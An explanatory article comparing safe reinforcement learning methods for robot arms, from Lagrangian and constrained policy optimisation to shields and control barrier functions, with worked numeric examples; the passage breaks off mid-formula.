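# Safe reinforcement learning for robot manipulation: constraint guarantees compared with learned safe sets

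## What does it mean for a learning robot to be safe?

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a system by trial and error while limiting the harm its errors can do. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) says the goal is to perform well while respecting safety constraints, both in training and in deployment. In robot manipulation, where an arm grasps, pushes, lifts or inserts things, the harm ranges from a cracked cup to an injured person. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines harm broadly, including damage to people and objects, broken constraints, and situations in which the robot can no longer recover the task.

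Engineers have two broad ways to limit that harm. They can specify constraints and enforce them, either in the training procedure or by checking each action against a known model of the robot and its surroundings. Or they can have the robot learn from data which situations are safe, and keep it within those. The two approaches are hard to compare because researchers use "safe" for several different properties.

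### One block between two others

In reinforcement learning, a robot repeatedly observes the *state* of the world, picks an *action*, and receives a *reward*, a number that is high when things go well. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to its next action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over an *episode*, which is one attempt at the task. At the start the robot does not know which actions lead to high reward, so it has to *explore* by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. On a physical arm, these actions can damage the robot or the objects around it.

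A simulated task in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) makes a good running example. A robot arm must grasp and lift a green block that stands close between two red ones. It has one camera facing the table, another on its wrist, and sensors for its joint angles and gripper. It may touch, push and even tilt the red blocks. It fails only if one of them topples, which the researchers define as leaning to within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of the table. A ban on all contact would be easier to state, but it would forbid many good ways of getting the gripper in.

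A reward for reaching and lifting the green block does not discourage the arm from knocking over the red ones. To address this, Nakamura and colleagues subtracted a penalty whenever a red block fell and tuned the weights of the different reward terms, but the trained policy still toppled a block in 36% of 50 trials. It had learned to lift the green block even when doing so knocked over a red one. The researchers concede that more tuning might have helped, but a penalty weight is an awkward way to express a safety requirement because nobody can tell from it how often blocks will fall.

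### Costs and budgets

The usual remedy is to keep harm and reward in separate accounts. Alongside the reward, the robot receives a *cost*, for instance 1 at the moment a red block falls and 0 otherwise. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is a decision problem in which the policy maximises reward while the expected total cost stays under a budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma_c^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

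Here π is the policy, and s, a, r and c are the state, action, reward and cost at step t of an episode that ends at step T. 𝔼 is the average over many episodes, and d is the budget. The discount factors γ and γ_c lie between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards and costs count for less. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget.

The number of falls a budget permits depends on how the cost is defined. Suppose d is 0.1 and there is no discounting. If the cost is 1 at the moment a block falls, the budget permits an average of one fall per ten episodes. If the cost is instead 1 for every step that a fallen block lies on the table, a block that falls halfway through a 100-step episode adds a cost of 50, and the budget permits an average of one such fall per 500 episodes.

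Discounting changes the meaning again because later violations count for less, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*. With γ_c at 0.99, a fall at step 28 counts as about 0.75 instead of 1, so a policy could topple a block at that step in 13% of episodes and stay within a budget of 0.1. Readers need to know all of these settings to understand what "satisfies the cost constraint" means for the blocks.

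A good optimiser will use up its safety budget when doing so earns more reward. Kushwaha and colleagues recount that Eitan Altman's 1999 theory of CMDPs showed that the best policy may have to choose randomly between actions to hit its limits exactly. Suppose a robot can use a quick lift that topples a block one time in five, or a slow lift that never does but earns less reward. Under a budget of 0.1 topples per lift, the optimal policy uses the quick lift half the time. This policy satisfies the constraint, but it still topples a block in one lift in ten on average.

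### Three kinds of constraint

Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, catalogue seven ways of writing a safety constraint. For comparing methods, three kinds matter most:

- A constraint on *expected total cost* limits an average over episodes, as in the CMDP formula.
- A constraint on the *probability of a violation* limits the share of episodes in which anything goes wrong: Pr(some state in the episode is a failure) ≤ δ.
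- A constraint on *every state visited* allows no failure at any step of any episode.

Whether a policy counts as safe depends on the type of constraint. Suppose a robot runs 1,000 episodes with a budget of 0.1 toppled blocks per episode on average. A policy that knocks over one block in each of 100 episodes and none in the rest meets the budget exactly, as does a policy that knocks over both red blocks in each of 50 episodes and none in the rest. If the constraint is instead a 5% limit on the probability of a violation per episode, only the second policy passes. Neither policy satisfies a constraint on every state, which even a single toppled block in the 1,000 episodes would violate.

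The probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities of each possible violation, which equals the expected number of violations. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to show that an undiscounted budget on expected violations is a conservative substitute for a limit on their probability. A policy with at most 0.1 expected violations per episode has at most a 10% chance of any violation. However, a policy can meet the 10% limit and still exceed the budget. For example, a policy that topples both blocks in 60 of 1,000 episodes has a violation probability of only 6% but 0.12 expected violations per episode. An engineer who uses the budget to enforce the probability limit therefore rejects some acceptable policies.

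*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety in three levels: constraint satisfaction guaranteed at all times, satisfaction with a stated probability, and satisfaction that is only encouraged. The lowest level includes penalty terms and limits on expected total cost, which are the most popular formulation in the field. The middle level states the probability for each time step separately, so a constraint that holds with probability 0.999 at each of 100 steps can still be violated in up to 10% of episodes.

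The right kind of constraint depends on how much damage a violation would do. If the robot knocks over a toy block, someone can stand it up again, so a constraint on the average may be enough. But exceeding a joint's torque limit even once can ruin a motor, and Kushwaha and colleagues give torque limits as a standard case for a constraint at every step. Policies under the stricter formulations usually earn less reward, according to Wachi and colleagues, because the constraint rules out risky shortcuts.

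### Fallen blocks and doomed blocks

A robot that reacts only after a block has fallen is too late to prevent the fall. Nakamura and colleagues demonstrated this with a 28-step sequence of actions known to end in failure. Halfway through, the arm hit the red blocks hard enough to topple them. A classifier trained to recognise fallen blocks did not detect a failure until step 28, when the blocks had toppled completely. A second learned function, which estimates whether any future action could still prevent a fall, classed the fall as unavoidable at step 14, as the blocks began to tip. This illustrates the difference between detecting a failure and predicting that one is unavoidable. It does not measure how much warning a robot usually gets, because it is a single sequence and relies on a learned estimate.

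The *failure set* contains the states in which a constraint is already broken, such as a block lying toppled. The *safe set* contains the states from which some available sequence of actions avoids the failure set. All other states form the *unsafe set*, which includes the failure set and the states from which failure can no longer be avoided, such as one in which a block has tipped too far for the robot to steady it. The failure set depends only on what people count as damage, while the safe set also depends on the physics and the robot. For example, an arm quick enough to steady a tipping block has a larger safe set than a slower one.

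Authors do not use these words consistently. Brunke and colleagues use "safe operating states" for states that break no constraint now, and Wachi and colleagues use "unsafe states" for those a policy must avoid. In the terms used here, the first are the complement of the failure set and the second are the failure set itself, and neither usage mentions doomed states. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that is within its position limit but moving too fast to stop before crossing it. A check of only the current state would classify that robot as safe until it crossed the limit. To keep a constraint at every step, a method must therefore use some information about the safe set, whether or not its designers use the term.

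### During learning and after it

A robot that never touches a red block after training may have knocked over thousands while learning. Brunke and colleagues ask for safety during learning, because hardware failures are expensive, and in deployment, because the robot may work near people. The two phases need separate measurements. The natural one for learning is the total number of violations before training ends, and for deployment it is the violation rate of the trained policy. If a robot topples a block in 30% of its first 1,000 practice episodes and in 1% of episodes afterwards, a paper could truthfully report either 300 toppled blocks or a 1% violation rate.

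Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by when they aim for safety. Those that constrain total cost typically aim for safety once training has converged and only encourage it before then, while those that impose a constraint at every step typically try to guarantee safety during training too.

A robot can also avoid the problem by practising in simulation, where toppling a block does no damage, or by learning *offline*, from recordings, without moving at all. Neither method shows that the resulting policy will behave well on the real arm. Making the recordings can also cause damage. Nakamura and colleagues collected 1,300 recordings for a physical experiment in which an arm picked up an open bag of sweets. In 150 of them, a demonstrator spilled sweets to give the system examples of spilling.

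### Reading a violation rate

Robot trials are slow, so most published violation rates come from a few dozen attempts, sometimes ten. A rate from so few trials carries a wide margin of error. One common way to express it is the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, applies to sets of ten trials. For k violations in n trials, with p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are

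$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With one violation in ten trials, the interval runs from 2% to 40%. With none in ten, it still reaches 28%.

In the block-lifting experiment, the penalised policy toppled blocks in 18 of 50 trials (a confidence interval of roughly 24% to 50%). When Nakamura and colleagues added a learned *safety filter*, which checks each proposed action before the arm executes it, the count fell to 10 of 50 (roughly 11% to 33%). The intervals overlap, and a standard test for two independent proportions gives a p-value of about 0.07. The improvement is probably real, but 50 trials are too few to be sure. If both versions start from the same block positions, McNemar's test, which uses only the starts where the two outcomes differ, can be more sensitive with the same number of trials.

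Comparing good policies takes many more trials than people often expect. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to evaluating robot policies, describes an example in which one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). The second policy still has an 11% chance of being the better one.

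A test record with no violations also needs caution. If a policy's true violation rate is p, the chance of 50 independent trials without a violation is (1 − p)^50. At p = 5.8%, that chance is still 5%. So after 50 clean trials, we can say with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below about 6%. For n clean trials, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, which medical researchers call the rule of three. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 clean trials, and below 0.1% about 3,000.

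*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper from medicine, adds the question of how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, which robotics researchers could ask more often. For example, a camera system that detects only toppled blocks will miss a block that the gripper squeezed hard enough to dent.

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and match the conditions the robot will meet later. *CORE-RL* (2026) bounds the failure probability of trained policies with an exact relative of the Wilson interval, so it draws a new starting state and new noise for every episode. Fifty attempts from nearly the same block positions contain less information than the formula assumes, and a long episode still counts as one trial. Repeated trials of one trained policy also do not show whether a second training run would produce an equally safe policy.

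### Three families of method

Kim and colleagues distinguish three grades of evidence for a safety claim. Formal evidence is a proof that holds within an explicit model but can fail where the world differs from that model. Statistical evidence bounds a probability under assumptions about the data. Empirical evidence is a record of what happened in particular tests, and it guarantees nothing about rare cases outside them. The grade a method can reach depends largely on what its designers know before the robot moves.

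*Constrained optimisation* trains the policy to earn reward while keeping violations within a set limit, usually by adjusting the weight of a penalty during training. It needs no model of how blocks tip, but it learns what to avoid from violations that occur. A *shield* is a safety filter that its designers prove correct using a known model of the system and its constraints. Gao and colleagues note that the proof is only as reliable as the model, and that it is hard to get an adequate model for tasks that involve a lot of contact.

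A *learned safe set* relies on data instead of a known model, so it does not reliably protect the robot in situations the data doesn't cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes an example from a simulated navigation task in which the training recordings never showed the robot entering the failure region. When the learned model had to predict such an entry, it predicted that the robot would jump out of the region to a safe place.

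| Family | How it limits harm | What it must have in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained optimisation | Trains the policy to keep expected cost within a budget | A cost signal that registers violations, and a budget |
| Shields | Block or correct any action that the model cannot show to be safe | A trustworthy model of the robot and its surroundings, and constraints written in the model's terms |
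| Learned safe sets | Estimate which states are safe and override actions that would leave them | Recorded experience with failures labelled, covering unsafe behaviour as well as safe |

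## What do Lagrangian and other constrained optimisation methods guarantee?

The Lagrangian method turns a constrained problem into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem by putting a price on cost. Write J_R(π) and J_C(π) for a policy's expected total reward and cost, with d as the budget. The *Lagrangian* combines them:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

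λ is called the *multiplier*. Suppose an opponent picks λ for each policy to make this expression as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can lower the expression without limit by raising λ. For a policy within budget, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves only the reward. The policy that scores best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward within the budget.

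Training algorithms swap the order of maximising over policies and minimising over multipliers. They search for the multiplier λ that minimises the best achievable value of the Lagrangian. If reward and cost share a discount factor, finding the best policy for a fixed λ is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of r − λc at each step.

### One round of training

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe a typical training loop. The robot runs a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the algorithm averages their total costs to estimate J_C. It then updates the multiplier:

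$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + K_I\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

Next it adjusts the policy to increase J_R − λJ_C, using two neural networks called *critics* that estimate future reward and future cost. It divides the step by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier does not cause a huge change. Then the robot collects a new batch.

Suppose the arm that lifts a green block from between two red ones has a budget of 10 toppled blocks per 100 episodes, and its current policy topples 20. λ starts at 1 and K_I is 0.1. Suppose each policy update changes the number of toppled blocks by 10 × (1 − λ), so the number rises when λ is below 1 and drops when λ is above 1. Real policies respond less regularly, but this simplified case is enough to show where the problem comes from.

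At the first update the arm is 10 falls over budget, so the multiplier rises to 2 and the policy update cuts falls to 10. This matches the budget, so the multiplier stays at 2, and the next policy update cuts falls to zero. The arm is now 10 under budget, so the multiplier drops to 1 and then to 0 over two updates. With no penalty left, falls climb back to 20 and the cycle repeats.

| Update | Falls per 100 episodes, standard rule | New λ, standard rule | Falls per 100 episodes, with proportional term | New λ, with proportional term |
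|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 6 | 20 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The standard multiplier is a running total of past excesses (*integral control*), so it lags behind the cost. Over the six updates, an average of exactly 10 blocks fall, but two of the six policies topple twice as many as the budget allows. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks in which robots drive or walk to goals past hazards.

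Their remedy comes from industrial controllers. *PID control* sets the multiplier from three terms (proportional, integral and derivative):

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here Δ is the current excess J_C − d, I is the running total of excesses, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The right-hand columns of the table show the effect of adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.1. At the first update the integral part rises to 2 and the proportional part adds 1, so falls decrease from 20 to zero. The cost is then below the budget, which lowers both parts, and falls return to 10 and stay there. These gains happen to suit the example perfectly. The derivative term, which the table leaves out, raises the multiplier while the cost is still rising towards the budget.

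In Safety Gym, proportional control damped most of the oscillation and kept rewards high over a wide range of settings. Raising K_I alone also damped it, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and rewards were lower. *Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between PID and standard multipliers, even after considerable tuning.

### What zero duality gap means

Swapping the order of the two searches could in principle change the answer. Searching over multipliers gives a value D\* that is never below P\*, the best reward available within the budget. The difference D\* − P\*, called the *duality gap*, is zero for many convex problems. The standard proof of this does not apply here, because the reward and cost of a policy are not convex functions of the policy.

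*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is zero anyway. The proof describes a policy by how often the robot visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Expected reward and cost are linear in these frequencies, and some policy can achieve any weighted mixture of two policies' frequencies. Written in terms of these frequencies, the problem is a linear programme.

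The theorem's stated conditions are that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). With a budget of zero, no policy can meet Slater's condition, because the number of falls cannot be negative. The theorem therefore does not cover the constraint that nothing ever breaks, which is often the one people want most.

It also applies to the set of all randomised policies, whereas a robot's policy is a neural network of fixed size. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, Paternain and colleagues show that the optimal value shifts by at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100ε times the constant. They add that most networks used in practice output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution, so these networks cannot represent every policy.

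The duality gap can be positive when the physics is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example of this, in which the transition probabilities lie in a known range and the policy must cope with the worst case. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. An engineer who wants a budget to hold for the worst friction in some range therefore cannot rely on the 2019 theorem.

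### Why a zero gap does not give a safe policy

Even where the theorem applies, it only shows that two optimal values are equal. In the earlier example, the robot's best policy within its budget was an equal mix of a quick lift, which topples a block one time in five, and a slow lift that never does. If the quick lift earns a reward of 10 and the slow one 8, then with a multiplier of λ they score 10 − 0.2λ and 8. The best response is always the quick lift when λ is below 10, which breaks the budget, and always the slow lift when λ is above 10, which gives up reward unnecessarily. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two scores the same, including always using the quick lift, so knowing the correct multiplier is not enough to determine which mixture the robot should use.

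*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar counterexample, in which a robot must divide its time between regions, and argues that such cases are common. Unlike many constrained problems, an ordinary decision problem always has a deterministic optimal policy.

They also prove that if the multiplier keeps updating and the robot always follows the best policy for the multiplier's current value, the long-run average cost meets the constraints with probability one. This guarantee covers the whole sequence of policies, so an engineer cannot stop at some update and assume that the latest policy is safe. In the toppling table, the policy after the fourth update is on budget, but the policy after the fifth is at twice the budget.

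To solve this, they train one policy that takes the multiplier as an extra input, and they keep updating the multiplier after deployment. The lifting robot would then switch to slow lifts after a run of falls and back to quick ones later. In a simulated test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met the required share of time for each region. On a real arm, this approach needs a sensor that detects falls during deployment, and the arm would still topple blocks at up to the allowed rate.

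### Constrained Policy Optimization

Because Lagrangian training can pass through many unsafe policies, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, looked for an update that keeps every policy close to the budget. Their algorithm, CPO, computes a new multiplier from scratch at each step instead of accumulating one. It relies on the *advantage* of an action, which is how much more future reward or cost the action brings than the current policy's usual choice. Starting from policy π_k, CPO looks for the policy with the highest expected reward advantage, subject to two limits:

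$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

The first limit predicts the new policy's cost from data collected with the old one. The second keeps the new policy inside a *trust region*, where its action probabilities differ little from the old policy's, so that the prediction stays reasonably accurate. Achiam and colleagues proved how wrong it can be:

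$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

ε is the largest change, over all states, in the expected future cost if the robot chose its next action by the new policy and then went back to the old one.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 0.141 and (1 − γ)² is 0.0001, so the slack is about 1,400ε. If a fall has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the expected cost can never exceed 1. With a budget of 0.1, the bound then rules out any possible expected cost only if ε is below about 0.0006. If the new policy raises the expected cost by 0.01 in even one state, the bound allows 14 falls per episode, although at most one can occur. Reducing the slack to 0.1 at that ε would require a trust region about 20,000 times smaller.

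The slack is large because a small change in behaviour also changes which states the robot visits later, and these effects accumulate over roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps. At γ = 0.9, the slack would be only about 13ε. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) correctly describes CPO as bounding the worst-case violation at each update, but for long manipulation episodes the bound is usually too loose to certify anything.

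The algorithm used in practice also approximates the one in the proof. It replaces the cost limit with a linear estimate, shrinks the step until sampled data appear to satisfy the constraints, and switches to reducing cost alone if it finds no acceptable step. Achiam and colleagues recommend including a safety margin, for example by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost.

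In their simulations, CPO held the cost close to its limit for a point robot, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. A Lagrangian baseline did worse, and the ant's cost spiked when it learned to run, around iteration 350. But Stooke and colleagues cite a later Safety Gym study, from 2019, in which simple Lagrangian methods matched or beat CPO. *CSPO* (2026) describes C-TRPO, a 2025 successor to CPO that builds the constraint into the measure of distance between policies, so that steps become more cautious near the limit. Like CPO, it needs a recovery step when the policy has become unsafe.

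### Carrying the budget in the state

CPO and the Lagrangian method both constrain the average cost over episodes. Sauté RL aims to satisfy the constraint *almost surely*, meaning with probability one in each episode. It adds the remaining share of the safety budget to the robot's observations. This number starts at 1 and falls whenever the robot incurs a cost. Once it drops below zero, the algorithm replaces the task reward with a large penalty. Ordinary reinforcement learning can solve this modified problem, and the policy can choose safer actions as the budget runs out.

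The same budget is stricter when the constraint must hold almost surely. If each toppled block has a cost of 1, a budget of 0.1 permits no falls, because a single fall exceeds it.

*Saute RL* tests its method on a simulated car that drives to goals past hazards. During training, the method's mean safety cost was 0.22, compared with 16.8 for CPO, 16.7 for a standard Lagrangian method and 13.7 for the PID version. Its task reward was 2.81, slightly below the 2.91 of the other three. At least 99% of its episodes had no cost, so the rest must have averaged at least 22 each for the mean to reach 0.22. Because these figures come from training, they do not show whether the finished policy meets the almost-sure goal. The method learns about the penalty by incurring it, so it does not prevent damage early in training.

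### Methods from 2026

Recent work mostly tries to make training steadier and less wasteful. The most relevant to manipulation is *PPO-EAL*, by Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026). It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, and adds a squared penalty to the Lagrangian:

$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\max\big(0,\ J_C(\pi)-d\big)^2$$

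The extra term is zero when the policy is within the budget and grows quickly as the policy exceeds it. Ding and colleagues prove that, if λ is already close to its optimal value, a finite β is enough to ensure that the stationary points of this objective that satisfy the constraints match candidate solutions of the original problem. Simpler penalty methods may need a very large weight, which makes training unstable. A variant with "momentum" also raises the multiplier when cost is increasing, much like the derivative term in PID control.

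The proof does not give a value for β. Ding and colleagues set β equal to the multiplier's learning rate, and when they made it 50 or 100 times larger on a walking robot, the policy broke some of its limits. Results also varied between training runs. With momentum, only two of five runs on the walking robot clearly met all three limits.

In simulation, a seven-joint Franka arm had to reach random poses while exceeding a joint speed limit and a hand speed limit no more than 0.1% of the time each. Plain PPO exceeded the joint limit 0.51% of the time and the hand limit 2.9% of the time. The momentum variant reduced these rates to 0.089% and 0.082%, with a reward of 33.7 compared with 18.5 for PPO. An earlier augmented Lagrangian method also met both 0.1% targets, with a reward of 33.8, so this task does not show a benefit from the new formulation itself.

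Ding and colleagues then moved a policy from simulation to a physical arm that fits a gear onto a shaft. In 20 hardware tests per policy, it succeeded 80% of the time (95% interval about 58–92%), compared with 30% for plain PPO (about 15–52%), so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Mean peak contact force in successful trials fell from 53.4 newtons to 28.7, and to 21.5 with momentum. All three means were above the 15-newton force threshold used in training.

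The constraint limited only how often the force exceeded 15 newtons, so a peak above that does not by itself violate it. A spike of 50 newtons counts the same as one of 16, so someone worried about cracked gears would need a different cost function. The published forces leave out failed attempts, in which a jammed gear might produce the hardest contacts. The hardware test compared the method only with plain PPO, so it supports training with a force constraint but cannot show that this method handles one better than a standard Lagrange multiplier would.

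Two other methods work with *off-policy* learning, which reuses stored experience and so needs fewer trials. Their evidence comes from simulated walking and navigation.

*COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) addresses errors in the critics. To avoid overoptimism, algorithms often train several critics and subtract a margin for their disagreement. Doing this separately for reward and safety can make the robot too cautious to learn the task. COP-Q keeps the full margin on safety but adjusts the reward margin for the correlation between the two estimates. In a humanoid task where that correlation averaged −0.41, the formula roughly halves the reward margin. The trained humanoid fell in 31 of 1,000 test episodes, while three baselines fell in 912 to 970. For the four-legged ant, the results did not clearly differ.

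COP-Q lost its advantage, and training became unstable for some robots, when Li and colleagues used a safety signal that recorded only whether the robot was still upright. This weakness matters for manipulation because a signal that records only whether a block has toppled is of the same kind.

*SGPC*, by Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), addresses a problem that arises when a policy comes within its cost budget: the multiplier falls, and pursuing reward leads the policy to exceed the budget again. When the cost critic predicts that an action is unsafe, the algorithm samples small changes to it and trains the policy towards a nearby action with lower predicted cost. A second multiplier controls the strength of this guidance and keeps its value after the policy becomes safe. The correction happens only in training, so the robot still executes its original action.

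Both versions of SGPC kept their mean test cost below the limit of 25 on all eight simulated tasks. CPO's mean cost exceeded the limit on six, though Liu and colleagues note that CPO may need more training. Standard Lagrangian methods exceeded it in 7 of 16 combinations of task and algorithm, and PID versions in 5 of 16, which suggests a modest benefit from PID control. Individual episodes can still exceed the limit when the mean is below it. On one navigation task, SGPC had a mean cost of 12.6 and a standard deviation of 16.7, which is possible only if some results were above 25.

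### Costs that can be traded off

Constrained optimisation has practical advantages despite these weak guarantees. It needs neither a model of the physics nor a backup policy for emergencies. After training, the robot runs its policy with no extra check before each action, which avoids added delay and the risk of a filter interrupting a good grasp by mistake. The approach can also handle several costs at once, each with its own multiplier.

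A budget is also easier to set than a penalty weight. When Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated ant with fixed penalties, it incurred very high constraint costs at a weight of 1 and never learned to earn reward at a weight of 5. An engineer who can tolerate one dropped part in a hundred can set that as the budget and let training find the weight.

This makes the family suitable for limiting energy use, wear, or brief excursions above a cautious speed limit, where a little more harm may be worth a better result. Lagrangian methods are common baselines in manipulation tests, and SafeVLA used one to train a large model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. A guarantee about the average is unsuitable for damage that must never happen. Ding and colleagues describe their constraints as soft and plan to add a shield.

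## When can a robot be kept from ever breaking a constraint?

A constraint on every state a robot visits allows no violations, so the robot cannot learn to respect it by breaking it. A guarantee that covers the first minute of training must be based on what people know before the robot moves. Engineers use that knowledge to find a set of states that contains no failures and in which the robot always has at least one action that keeps it inside the set, whatever happens in its surroundings. Control engineers call such a set *invariant*.

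A safety filter then lets through only the actions that keep the robot in the set. If the robot starts inside, it is still inside after one step, and by induction after every later step. This argument does not depend on the policy, so it holds for an untrained network that acts at random as well as for a trained one.

### A shield computed from a finite model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes such a set for systems that a finite model can describe. Its worked example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the inlet valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for three seconds to limit wear. A learning algorithm operates the valve to save heating energy, but is not told in advance how energy use depends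 on the water level.

The engineer writes the rules in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events, with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". Software turns the rules into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks events and enters an error state when a rule is broken. A second automaton, the *abstraction*, lists what the tank could do next in each situation. It can be crude but must include everything that can really happen. The two automata define a game with 602 states, in which an opponent picks the next water level from those the abstraction allows and the controller responds by opening or closing the valve.

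Software solves the game by working backwards from the error states. It marks these as lost, then repeatedly marks every state from which the opponent can force the system into a lost state, until it finds no more. The remaining states form the *winning region*, which is the model's safe set. The shield permits an action only if every state it could lead to is in this region.

For the tank, this rules out opening the valve above 93 litres. At 94 litres, with no outflow, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second would fill the tank to 100 litres before the valve could close. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. If the valve closed at 3 litres, the tank could run dry in the three seconds before the valve may open again.

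Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the shielded system starts in the winning region and the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, the system never breaks the rules and always has at least one action left. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far could then force a violation, whatever the controller did later.

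A shield can remove unsafe actions from the options before the learner chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. With replacement, the learner can receive a penalty for the rejected action or the reward that the substitute earned. Either way, engineers cannot count on the final policy to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

In simulation, shielded learners broke no rules, and most learned faster than unshielded ones. On a driving task, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shields for the car, the tank and two gridworlds (worlds made of square cells) each took at most two seconds to compute.

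That speed depends on small models. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports that current methods can handle billions of states. A seven-joint arm has seven joint angles and seven speeds, and dividing each into ten levels already gives 10¹⁴ combinations before the model includes any objects. Engineers can leave out features that do not affect safety, such as the location of the goal, but an arm's angles and speeds usually affect it.

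*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the modelling step for gridworlds. A single command writes a formal model of the simulated world, and the software computes the shield once, before training. This works because a gridworld's exact rules already exist as code, which is not true of a physical gripper pushing a block.

### Shields that accept some risk

An absolute shield treats a rare sensor fault as if it could happen at any moment, and sometimes no action is safe against every possibility. In that case no shield exists, and Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirement. A *probabilistic shield* permits an action if acting as safely as possible afterwards would keep the robot's chance of failure within the next h steps at or below a threshold ε.

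This rule does not cap the robot's total risk at ε. Suppose a quick lift has an 8% chance of toppling a block, a slow lift has no chance of doing so, and ε is 10%. The shield permits the quick lift because the robot could use slow lifts afterwards. It applies the same test at the next lift and permits the quick one again. After four quick lifts, the chance that at least one has toppled a block is 28%. Könighofer and colleagues describe this weakness with a similar example. A shield that tracks past risks would avoid it, but they note that such shields are harder to compute and tend to be overcautious.

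*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) presents a method that adds information to the state and uses it to restrict the available actions. If the dynamics relevant to safety are known, the method provably keeps the undiscounted probability of failure within a limit during both training and use.

Allowing a small risk can improve a robot's performance. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone to fly past buildings in a wind that had a 5% chance of displacing it. With the allowed risk ε set to 3% or 5% over 20 steps, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield. It also did better than with ε at zero, which forced it to take a long detour.

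### A barrier in front of a wall

For continuous motion, engineers can describe an invariant set with a formula instead of a list of states. A *control barrier function* h is a smooth function of the robot's state that is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024) call the set where h ≥ 0 "the safe set". In the terms used here, that set is an invariant part of the safe set and may be much smaller than the whole.

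The standard theory covers robots whose motion has the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the control input. It requires that

$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

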